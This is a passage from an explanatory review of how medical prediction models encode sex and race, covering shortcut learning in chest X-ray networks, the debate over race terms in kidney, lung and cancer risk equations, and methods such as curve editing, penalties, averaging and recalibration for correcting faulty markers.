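The second image model also shows why the check for redundant encoding needs a flexible method. After the removal, a neural network recognised sex with an AUC of 0.994, while a linear model reached only 0.68. Checking with the linear model alone might have suggested that most of the information had gone.

Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with two heart conditions, and found that the gaps between age groups did not improve overall. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. If a model gives every young patient too low a risk, more of those who are ill will fall below the cut-off for diagnosis, but the ranking of young patients by risk, and so the AUC within the group, will stay the same. Removing age could correct such an error without affecting the gap in AUC.

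### Do fairness corrections transfer to other hospitals?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston for four diagnostic tasks. They compared patients by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. In the examples they report, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also differed more between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. This fits the idea that the networks use demographics as a shortcut but does not prove it, because networks can differ in other ways.

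Training methods that suppress an attribute or protect the worst-served group reduced these gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. For example, ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and networks trained with these methods could close that gap. But among networks trained to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

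The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. The researchers correlated the networks' fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured by age, to −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung, with fairness measured by race and sex combined.

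A gap in error rates between men and women can appear when a model is moved to a new site. In one example, a network trained on the CheXpert images from California wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Yang and colleagues also studied how developers should choose a network when they have data from only one hospital. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the original data. This is a reason to prefer weak encoding, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap at a particular hospital. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers,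 told Trafton that hospitals should thoroughly evaluate any outside model on their own data.

### The cost of removing every trace

Even if weak encoding is good, removing an attribute completely can backfire when a disease is more common in one group, as Parikh and colleagues show. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease. A model with no trace of the group has to diagnose the same share of patients in both. If it diagnoses 20%, it must miss at least a third of the ill patients in the first group and wrongly diagnose at least 10% of the second group. Whatever share it diagnoses, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in how common the disease is.

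A less drastic aim is to remove group differences separately among ill patients and among healthy ones. The model can then still diagnose more people in the group where the disease is more common. Parikh and colleagues compared both aims on CheXpert X-rays, using sex as the attribute, after dropping half of the women with the disease to widen the difference between the sexes. These are their results for fluid in the lungs.

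| Training | AUC for recognising sex | AUC for the disease | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Remove sex overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Remove sex among ill and healthy patients separately | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On these X-rays, both kinds of removal made the error rates more equal but the calibration less equal. Removing the attribute overall did much more damage in Dutch census data, where it increased the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Separate removal reduced the gap to 0.03 and left the AUC at 0.89. None of the methods removed every trace of the attribute, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because their methods also left some of it in place. They recommend keeping only as much demographic information as the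 model needs for accurate, robust and fair predictions.

Separate removal also has an advantage when a model moves to another hospital. If the disease is more common in one group there, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before, the model's internal values still match between groups among the ill and among the healthy. With overall removal, the values no longer match, because that group now has a different mix of ill and healthy patients. A change in how common the disease is does not by itself alter any group's error rates if the cut-off for diagnosis stays the same. So when equal error rates fail to carry over to another hospital, the images, the labels or the cut-off have probably changed as well.

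## Should race and sex be removed from risk equations?

Clinicians enter a patient's race directly into many risk equations, whereas an image model may infer it from the pixels. These equations are usually short, and anyone can see how much weight each marker has. Hospitals and professional bodies have removed race from several of them in recent years, so we know more about removing race on a national scale than about removing any other marker.

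### The case for removing race

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists race-adjusted tools from eight medical specialties. One score, which estimates the risk of death in patients with heart failure, added three points for anyone who was not Black. A Black patient with the same results therefore had a lower estimated risk and might receive less care. A calculator for heart surgery raised a low-risk patient's estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586% when the patient's race was changed from White to Black. Its developers included race because outcomes differed between groups, and acknowledged that they did not know why.

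Vyas and colleagues argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to genetic differences, since people vary more within racial groups than between them. Differences in outcomes between racial groups are more likely to reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. An equation that gives race a coefficient treats such a difference as a fixed trait of the patient. If doctors then withhold a treatment because the equation predicts a poor result, they perpetuate past inequality.

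The biological rationale for using race was often weak too. Some researchers attributed higher creatinine in Black patients to greater muscle mass, but later analyses cast doubt on this. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2023), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts traced the race adjustment of lung tests to Samuel Cartwright, a physician who used lung measurements in the 1850s to defend slavery. A score for kidney stones gave 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but race did not predict the outcome in an external test.

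Vyas and colleagues do not want doctors to ignore race, but they propose asking three questions about any race adjustment: whether robust evidence supports it, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequity. An adjustment could make predictions more accurate and still worsen inequity.

Many defenders of race adjustment agree that race is a social category. They argue that it can still provide information about risk that an equation otherwise lacks, and that removing it may cause the equation to misstate risk for the patients the removal is meant to protect. The evidence for this varies by equation.

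### Kidney function

A 2009 equation estimates the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine. In the data used to develop it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured rate, so the equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. The kidney specialist Pranav Garimella told the medical news site HCPLive that laboratory reports typically gave two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

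The same research group published a version without race in 2021. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the two equations are:

2009: rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6, the 2009 equation gives an estimated kidney filtration rate of 21.4 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size) and the 2021 equation gives 19.7. The difference matters because American patients who are not yet on dialysis need a rate below 20 to earn priority on the transplant waiting list, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some hospitals had dropped the race factor of 1.159 from the 2009 equation, which would give him a rate of 18.5.

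The developers compared all the versions with directly measured rates in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. Cystatin C, in the last row, is another blood marker of kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
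| 2021, with cystatin C and without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

The gap between the two groups' errors was 7.6 whether the developers dropped the factor or refitted the equation. Refitting only divided the error between the groups, and the split depends on each group's share of the training data, which was 31.5% Black.

These errors are tolerable for most individuals, since at least 85% of estimates in both groups fell within 30% of the measured rate under every version. But they move many people in the population across a diagnostic threshold. The developers projected that the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the estimated share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lower it among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%.

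Adding cystatin C reduced the gap to 3.0. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, describes another study in which race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. In that study, removing race from the creatinine equations caused errors that remained after the researchers accounted for other known influences on creatinine. The race factor was evidently a proxy for something that affects creatinine and that nobody has fully identified.

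A lower estimate of kidney function can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also make a patient ineligible for a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early cancer trials. When the race factor was dropped without refitting the equation, 61% to 163% more patients would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that the refitted 2021 equation had a minimal effect on diabetes drug treatment in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that the 2021 equation identified slightly more kidney disease among adults of African ancestry in Amsterdam, with almost no change in estimated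 heart risk.

### What happened on the transplant waiting list

The best evidence on what happens to patients after a marker is removed comes from American kidney transplants. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the national transplant network banned race-based kidney equations in July 2022. In January 2023, the network began to restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed.

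HealthDay reports that a study published in March 2026 covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 had received such credits by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, while the average wait is three to five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. Garimella told HCPLive that this did not reduce transplants for other groups. Total transplants were increasing at the time, which may have helped, because when the number of kidneys is fixed, moving one candidate up the list pushes others down.

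The study measured the effect of the credits, so it does not show which equation estimates kidney function better or whether the new equation gets more people onto the list. Garimella considers getting onto the list the remaining obstacle. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* calls for research on longer-term outcomes and on differences in how consistently transplant centres used the credits. The centres could find the affected candidates only because their records still included race.

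### Lung function

Doctors judge a breathing test by comparing the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. American doctors long included race as well. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* shows how much this choice affects the results. Black participants were expected to blow out an average of 3.5 litres of air in one second by the standard for White people and 3.0 litres by the standard for Black people. The share of them judged to have impaired lungs was 36.9% by the first standard and 9.3% by the second.

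The dispute is about what counts as healthy. If the Black volunteers whose readings set the standard had more undetected lung damage, perhaps from polluted air, the race adjustment treats that damage as normal. If their lower readings were harmless, removing the adjustment labels healthy people as ill.

Later illness provides a partial check on lung-function equations. In data on 369,077 people, the race-based equations of 2012 and the race-neutral ones of 2022 ranked patients about equally well for symptoms, hospital admissions, new disease and death, with AUCs that differed by about 0.01 at most. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* likewise found that using race did not improve models of breathlessness or damage on CT scans. But the decisions here depend on cut-offs rather than ranking. At the usual cut-off for a low result, the race-neutral equations generally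 flagged more Black patients who had or would develop a problem, and also more who would not. They tended to flag fewer White and Hispanic patients in both groups.

The projected effects across the United States are large:

| Result of switching to race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low readings without signs of blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
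| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe medical impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, but they show that one change can both help and harm the same person, who might lose a firefighting job and gain a disability payment. Similarly, in one study, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient, which might deny the patient a cure or prevent a dangerous complication.

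Hospitals have begun to switch anyway. Mass General Brigham reports that it and UCSF recently adopted the race-neutral equation. Their patients' outcomes could test the projections, which assume that every decision follows the cut-offs.

### Cancer models that miss more disease without race

In kidney and lung tests, adjusting for race made Black patients look healthier. In some cancer models, it raises their estimated risk, and a higher estimate leads to more care.

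In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 Southern California patients who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups. They compared a model without race with one that included race and let its effect vary with the cancer's stage. They counted a predicted risk of 5% or more as a warning.

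| Patients | Recurrences missed, without and with race | False alarms among patients without recurrence, without and with race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% |

Adding race barely changed the overall share of missed recurrences (7.2% and 7.3%). Given the size of the groups, the model with race would miss roughly nine fewer recurrences among minority patients and ten more among White patients. Among Black patients, it would miss about one fewer recurrence but produce nearly 50 more false alarms.

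Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minorities. Their calibration results support this conclusion. The model without race underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk ones, and adding race largely corrected this. Their results for net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up, support the conclusion less. Adding race slightly lowered net benefit for Black patients, from 72.5% to 70.9% of the maximum. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit than using either model.

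The result for breast cancer is clearer. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, the predicted risks matched the actual ones best in every group when the model included race. Without race, the model overstated the risk for some groups and understated it for others. The model with race flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

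### Race as a correction for incomplete family histories

A race term can also correct for errors in how another marker is recorded. Having a relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but "no family history" in a record may mean only that the doctor didn't ask or the patient didn't know. If this is more common for Black patients, the entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them. A model that includes race can give family history a different weight in each group.

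Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. Black participants reported a relative with the cancer less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed it within ten years. In the model with race, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for White participants and by 2% for Black participants. The model without race raised the odds by 26% for everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants. Including race increased Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a screening programme based on the model would reach more of them. The AUC for Black participants hardly changed (0.608 to 0.611).

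Missing entries alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Suppose a family history doubles the risk from 1% to 2%, 10% of patients have one, and the records omit half of these. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have a recorded history and a 2% risk. The other 9,500 include 500 with an unrecorded history, which raises the group's average risk only from 1% to 1.05%. Patients with a recorded history would still have nearly twice the risk of the others. Many of the recorded histories would also have to be wrong, or the groups would have to differ in some other way, for a recorded history to lose almost all its predictive value.

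Chance may also contribute, since the margin of error around the difference is wide. The pattern persisted when Zink and colleagues added income, education and insurance. They describe under-recording as a contributor without ruling out other causes. The race term could improve predictions in these data whatever the cause, but a clinic that started taking better family histories would need to re-estimate it.

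*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* offers another sign that race can change what other markers mean. An automatic procedure did not select race for the model for all patients, and when the researchers added it anyway, its effect was small and uncertain. Yet the separate models for African American and European American patients shared only two markers, age and years of smoking. This is weak evidence, because selecting markers in smaller groups can produce different lists by chance. Still, a reviewer who looked only at the weight of race in the combined model might wrongly conclude that race made no difference.

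### Replacing race with a deprivation index

If race stands in for poverty and poor access to care, developers could try to measure those directly. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, introduced in 2023 to predict heart disease and stroke, leave out race and let clinicians add a deprivation index for the area where the patient lives.

How well a deprivation index can replace race depends on why the groups differ. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 Black patients and 200 of 1,000 White patients live in deprived areas, where the risk of a disease is 10%, compared with 5% elsewhere. The average risk is then 8% for Black patients and 6% for White patients. In this case the index accounts for the whole difference and predicts risk better than race. A model that used only race would estimate a risk of 8% for a Black patient outside a deprived area, whose true risk is 5%, and 6% for a White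 patient in a deprived area, whose true risk is 10%.

Suppose that Black patients also face an extra 2 percentage points of risk wherever they live, perhaps because doctors treat them less well. Their average risk rises to 10%, while White patients' average stays at 6%. A model with only the index predicts averages of 9.2% and 6.8%. It still understates the risk for Black patients, but by less than a model with neither marker, which predicts 8% for everyone.

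The family-history pattern remained after adjustment for income, education and insurance, so real data may resemble the second case. An area index is also cruder than those three measures, because it gives rich and poor neighbours the same score. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the index also partly reveals race. This may trouble someone who objects to any racial difference in predictions, though perhaps not someone who objects to race as a false biological category.

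### Why age and sex are less controversial

The 2021 kidney equation dropped race but kept age and sex. Vyas and colleagues compare the race factor of 1.159 in the 2009 equation with its sex factor of 1.018, but this understates the effect of sex, which also changes how the equation uses creatinine. At high creatinine levels, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than that of a man of the same age, which is a larger adjustment than the earlier one for race. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine of 3.6, the 2021 equation gives 14.8 for a woman and 19.7 for a man.

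Few people object to including age and sex in risk equations, because the questions that Vyas and colleagues ask about race have better answers for age and sex. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, and muscle mass and kidney function both decline with age. Age and sex categories are also more stable than racial ones. At the National Academies workshop, the physician Jennifer Tsai pointed out that the American census has repeatedly changed its racial categories. A coefficient for race may also be less accurate outside the population it was estimated in, and researchers have argued for a lower race factor in kidney equations for African Europeans than for African Americans.

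These are differences of degree. Greater muscle mass once seemed a plausible reason for the race factor too. A sex coefficient can also reflect unequal care. If doctors overlook heart disease in women, a model trained on recorded diagnoses will underestimate women's risk. An average for women can be wrong for a very muscular woman, just as an average for a racial group can be wrong for one of its members.

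Better measurements can make equations rely less on sex as well as race. In the equation that uses cystatin C alone, a woman's estimate is only about 7% lower than that of a man of the same age and with the same cystatin C level. In *Towards equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate without demographic characteristics*, Peng, Ang and colleagues (2022) consider equations that leave out age and sex too.

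### Which disagreements could data settle?

Researchers can test whether an equation's estimates match measured kidney function in each group, whether low lung readings in apparently healthy Black people precede disease, and whether patients live longer after a hospital changes its equations. They can also test whether race still improves predictions once a model includes better markers. The answers may differ between equations, so the evidence on kidneys, lungs and cancer doesn't support a general rule to either remove race or keep it.

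Even perfect data would not settle some other disagreements. A kidney equation that uses creatinine but not race cannot be right on average for both groups, so someone has to decide which group's error matters more. Lung specialists have to decide whether "normal" lung function means what people have now or what they would have had with cleaner air. For the colorectal model, a panel would have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed recurrence, and whether that number may differ by race.

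People often argue about whether to remove race or sex from an equation as if the question were purely scientific. In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force on the race factor in equations that estimate kidney function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the debate became known as a "duel over accuracy". Some people saw removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to record race as a yes-or-no entry.

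Clinicians who reject a hospital's watermark as a predictor expect it to fail at other hospitals, and an external test can show whether they are right. Those who reject race may expect the same of race, or they may believe that nobody should receive different care because of a racial average, even an accurate one. An external test can't refute that belief, but it can show how many patients in each group would be misclassified if a hospital acted on it.

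## What can be done instead of deleting a marker?

Deleting a marker discards all of its information, but the marker may be misleading over only part of its range, or only because of how staff recorded it. Other methods try to correct the fault and keep the rest of the information by changing the data, the training, the finished model or the predictions.

### Repairing the data

Once someone has traced a fault to the records, developers can correct the faulty values, such as the false coma scores in Boston, and retrain the model. The hospital would then have to correct new patients' scores in the same way, or the retrained model would receive scores with the same fault.

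If a marker leaks the outcome, changing when the model makes its prediction may be enough to fix the problem. For example, a model that makes a new prediction each day can use the number of days a patient has spent in hospital so far instead of the total length of the stay. In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017) used daily predictions for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. To focus on infections acquired there, they excluded patients who went home or were diagnosed before the third day.

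Developers can also try to record a hidden factor that makes other markers misleading, such as the chest drains in CheXpert's X-rays. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on the images that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had labelled for drains by hand, then used it to label the rest. Its AUC was 0.84 on only 60 test images, so they kept just the images with the highest and lowest scores, roughly the top and bottom tenths. These images probably show unusually clear cases, and a method that works on them may do worse when a drain is hard to see.

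How developers should use a recovered marker depends on the model's purpose. Intubation should be an input to an intensive care model, because intubation changes what a coma score means. Adding the chest drain as an input would only make the shortcut easier for the model to use, so Kina and Petersen used the drain labels to correct the model.

### Redrawing a risk curve

If the data can't be repaired, developers may be able to correct what the model learned from them. This is easiest in an additive model:

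log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

A user can change one marker's curve and leave the others alone. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program that lets physicians do this without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise steadily or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates the model's performance for all patients or for a chosen group. It also shows what the affected patients have in common and keeps a log of edits, which users can undo.

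A physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia model trained on the 14,199 patients, which had an AUC of 0.853.

| What the model had learned | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Risk drops sharply after age 100 | Gave these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones |
| Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Drew a straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Asthma lowers the risk | Set the effect of asthma to zero |

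The first edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It made the model predict death for two who had survived, so accuracy fell by 2/5,000, or 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

Setting the asthma curve to zero leaves the model's other curves unchanged, although any of them may have a similar fault. Deleting asthma and retraining the model could instead shift some of asthma's apparent benefit to related markers, such as chronic lung disease.

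The instant feedback helps users spot an edit that worsens the model's performance more than expected, but it can't show that an edit is right. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, in which people with asthma had received fast care, so removing the asthma effect will tend to make the model look worse. Wang, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that they need more evidence on whether asthma should raise the predicted risk and whether people over 100 really are at lower risk.

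An edit can also remove a real pattern. In a model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk went up and down as the breathing rate rose above normal. A straight line would have removed these fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately fast rates. The physician thought the plateau was real because children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe fast but seldom need treatment for sepsis. The team therefore used a tool that changes a curve only as much as needed to keep it from falling.

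Some edits depend on which mistakes the editor would rather have the model make. The sepsis model predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure than for those with moderately low pressure. Extreme readings are often measurement errors, but low pressure is also a sign of sepsis. The physician raised the predicted risk for every child with an extremely low reading, preferring false alarms from bad readings to a missed case.

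Wang, Kale and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment. Five thought it made sense that applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse, since they may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people should not get a lower score for having no debt. Another participant worried that users could add any relationship they liked.

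### Penalising instead of deleting

Experts can also influence the model while it is learning, through the penalty on large weights (regularisation) that the Boston researchers used to shrink disputed rules. Wang, Oh and colleagues start from the opposite kind of list, the markers that experts endorse. Let E be the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the endorsed markers, and U the sum of the absolute weights of all the others. The algorithm then minimises:

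average prediction error + λ × [ U + √(U² + E²) ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose several markers are exact copies of one another and their weights must add up to 1. The predictions are the same however the algorithm divides this total among the markers, so the penalty determines the division.

| Where the weight goes | U | E | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
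| Two endorsed markers, half each | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One endorsed marker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One endorsed and one other, half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| One other marker | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The algorithm will select the markers that experts endorse and divide the weight among them. An endorsed marker that doesn't help prediction can still receive a weight of zero. A marker that nobody endorsed can stay in the model if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds.

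In the *C. difficile* study, infectious disease specialists endorsed 264 of 4,739 yes/no markers. The researchers trained their models on earlier patients at a large American hospital and tested them on patients from the most recent year. They also predicted deaths in intensive care, where they treated the 16 markers from an established severity score as endorsed.

| Model | AUC, *C. difficile* | AUC, death |
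|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty (LASSO) | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Penalty favouring endorsed markers | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| Same penalty, with random endorsements | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Endorsed markers only | 0.598 | 0.754 |

Deleting every marker that the specialists had not endorsed made the infection model far worse. The penalty barely reduced the model's performance and moved the endorsed markers much higher in the ranking. On a measure that equals 1 when all the endorsed markers are at the top, their score rose from 0.032 to 0.204.

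The result with random endorsements suggests that a mistaken expert does little harm. But it also means that the AUC at the same hospital is almost the same for a good list as for a random one. The method works best when a sound marker and a doubtful one carry the same information. It doesn't remove a spurious marker that carries information the other markers lack, such as the hour of a blood test.

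### Training with the marker and averaging it out

Another approach is to let the model learn the marker's effect and then ignore the patient's own value. Researchers have developed it mainly for insurance, where European Union rules prohibit the use of gender in pricing. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that trains a model with the sensitive marker, then averages its predictions for each new customer over every possible value of that marker.

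This is not the same as never including the marker. Let μ(x, d) be the predicted risk when the doubtful marker has the value d and the other markers have the values x. The two approaches give:

marker never included: risk(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

marker averaged out: risk(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

The sums run over all values of d. In the first line, each value is weighted by its probability given the patient's other markers, so the model in effect estimates the missing marker from the others. In the second, each value is weighted by how common it is overall, so the model no longer uses the other markers to estimate the missing one.

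In the example of the two hospitals with different sodium ranges, staff recorded the disease in 30% of patients at A and 10% at B, and sodium itself was irrelevant.

| Sodium result | Risk with the hospital code deleted | Risk with the code averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| 136 (found only at A) | 30% | 20% |
| 140 (found at both) | 20% | 20% |
| 144 (found only at B) | 10% | 20% |

Averaging removes the hospital's influence without the need to find the markers that substitute for the hospital code. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), averaging and deletion give the same prediction if the sensitive marker adds no information about the outcome once the other markers are known.

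*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied averaging to doctors' notes. Its model classified 4,405 notes by whether they mentioned drug abuse. The notes came from pain patients in Washington State and intensive care patients in the MIMIC database. Drug abuse was mentioned in 41.1% of the pain patients' notes and 19.8% of the intensive care notes, a difference probably due to how the notes had been selected. An ordinary model can therefore learn to treat wording typical of the pain clinic as a sign of drug abuse.

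The researchers trained models on samples in which the rates of drug abuse were 50% and 20%, then varied the rates in the test notes. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the positive notes with few false alarms. When drug abuse became much more common in the intensive care notes, averaging out the source raised the score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on how the model represented the text. When it became even more concentrated in the pain clinic's notes, averaging lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02, because the source was a better clue than it had been in training.

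Averaging can do more harm than deletion when the marker helps the model interpret another one. In the diabetes simulation, a glucose reading of 130 meant an 87% risk after a small breakfast and a 1% risk after a large one. If half of all patients eat each breakfast, averaging gives everyone with that reading a risk of 44%. But if 90% of the patients with that reading ate the large breakfast, their true average risk is about 10%, which is what a model trained without breakfast size would predict.

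Averaging also does not settle the dispute over race in kidney equations. It would give everyone the same multiplier, somewhere between 1 and 1.159, so it could not eliminate the difference between the groups' errors.

The method also requires developers to know the marker's value for each training patient, which can be hard to obtain for something as sensitive as ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that can learn when only some patients' values are known. On artificial data with many values missing, it did much better than a model trained only on the complete records.

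### Weakening a known shortcut in images

For images, developers have to change how the network learns. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, separately and together.

Rebalancing shows the network more of the rare combinations. If most men in the training data have fluid around the lungs and most women don't, the developers repeat the images of healthy men and ill women until sex no longer predicts the disease. Disentanglement divides the network's internal values into two parts, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting sex. During training, the network minimises:

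errors on both tasks + λ × dependence between the two parts

One measure of dependence is distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are statistically independent.

The researchers selected chest X-rays so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, then reversed the pattern in one of the tests. They did the same with retinal scans, using an artificial image distortion instead of sex as the shortcut.

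| Training method | AUC, ordinary X-ray test | AUC, reversed X-ray test | AUC, reversed retina test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Müller and Berens found that the combination performed most consistently across their datasets, but on the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The combination removed more information about sex from the part of the network used for diagnosis. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from that part with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after both, compared with 50% by guessing. Training with a different measure of dependence, based on mutual information, matched the combination on the X-rays without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes instead of three.

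Both methods need a label for the shortcut on every training image. Rebalancing also needs at least a few examples of each combination of shortcut and disease, because it repeats existing images. The benefits were often small when the shortcut was only moderately associated with the disease.

### Calibrating each group to the same prevalence

Kina and Petersen argue that a network may have learned the signs of disease perfectly well and gone wrong only in how it weighs them against the shortcut. If 75% of training patients with a chest drain have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without a drain do, a well-calibrated model will start from very different risks in the two groups. Their correction converts a predicted risk r from the group's prevalence, π, to a common prevalence, π*:

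corrected risk = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ]

If both groups are assigned the same prevalence of 50%, the risk for a patient with a drain falls from 75% to 50%, and the risk for a patient without one rises from 50% to 75%. The second patient now ranks higher, as they should, because their X-ray raised their risk above their group's average and the first patient's did not.

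The researchers fit a separate correction for each group on validation images, giving ill and healthy patients equal total weight. They tested the corrections on 100 images, half of which followed the shortcut (a drain with a pneumothorax, or neither) and half of which went against it (only one of the two).

For a standard network, the AUC was 0.995 on the first half and 0.23 on the second, where it usually ranked healthy patients with drains above ill patients without them. After the correction, the AUC was 0.73 on both halves. The network had therefore learned useful signs of a pneumothorax, although this was not apparent from its original scores. The AUC on the first half fell because the corrected scores no longer used the drain.

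The correction can overshoot. With the foundation model MedSigLIP, it lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.76 on images that fit the shortcut and raised it from 0.57 to 0.87 on images that went against it. The correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen offer a training penalty that avoids this requirement by keeping the average score the same with and without a drain, separately for ill and healthy patients. A corrected score is the patient's actual risk only if the disease is as common as the chosen prevalence.

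### Learning from a clean teacher

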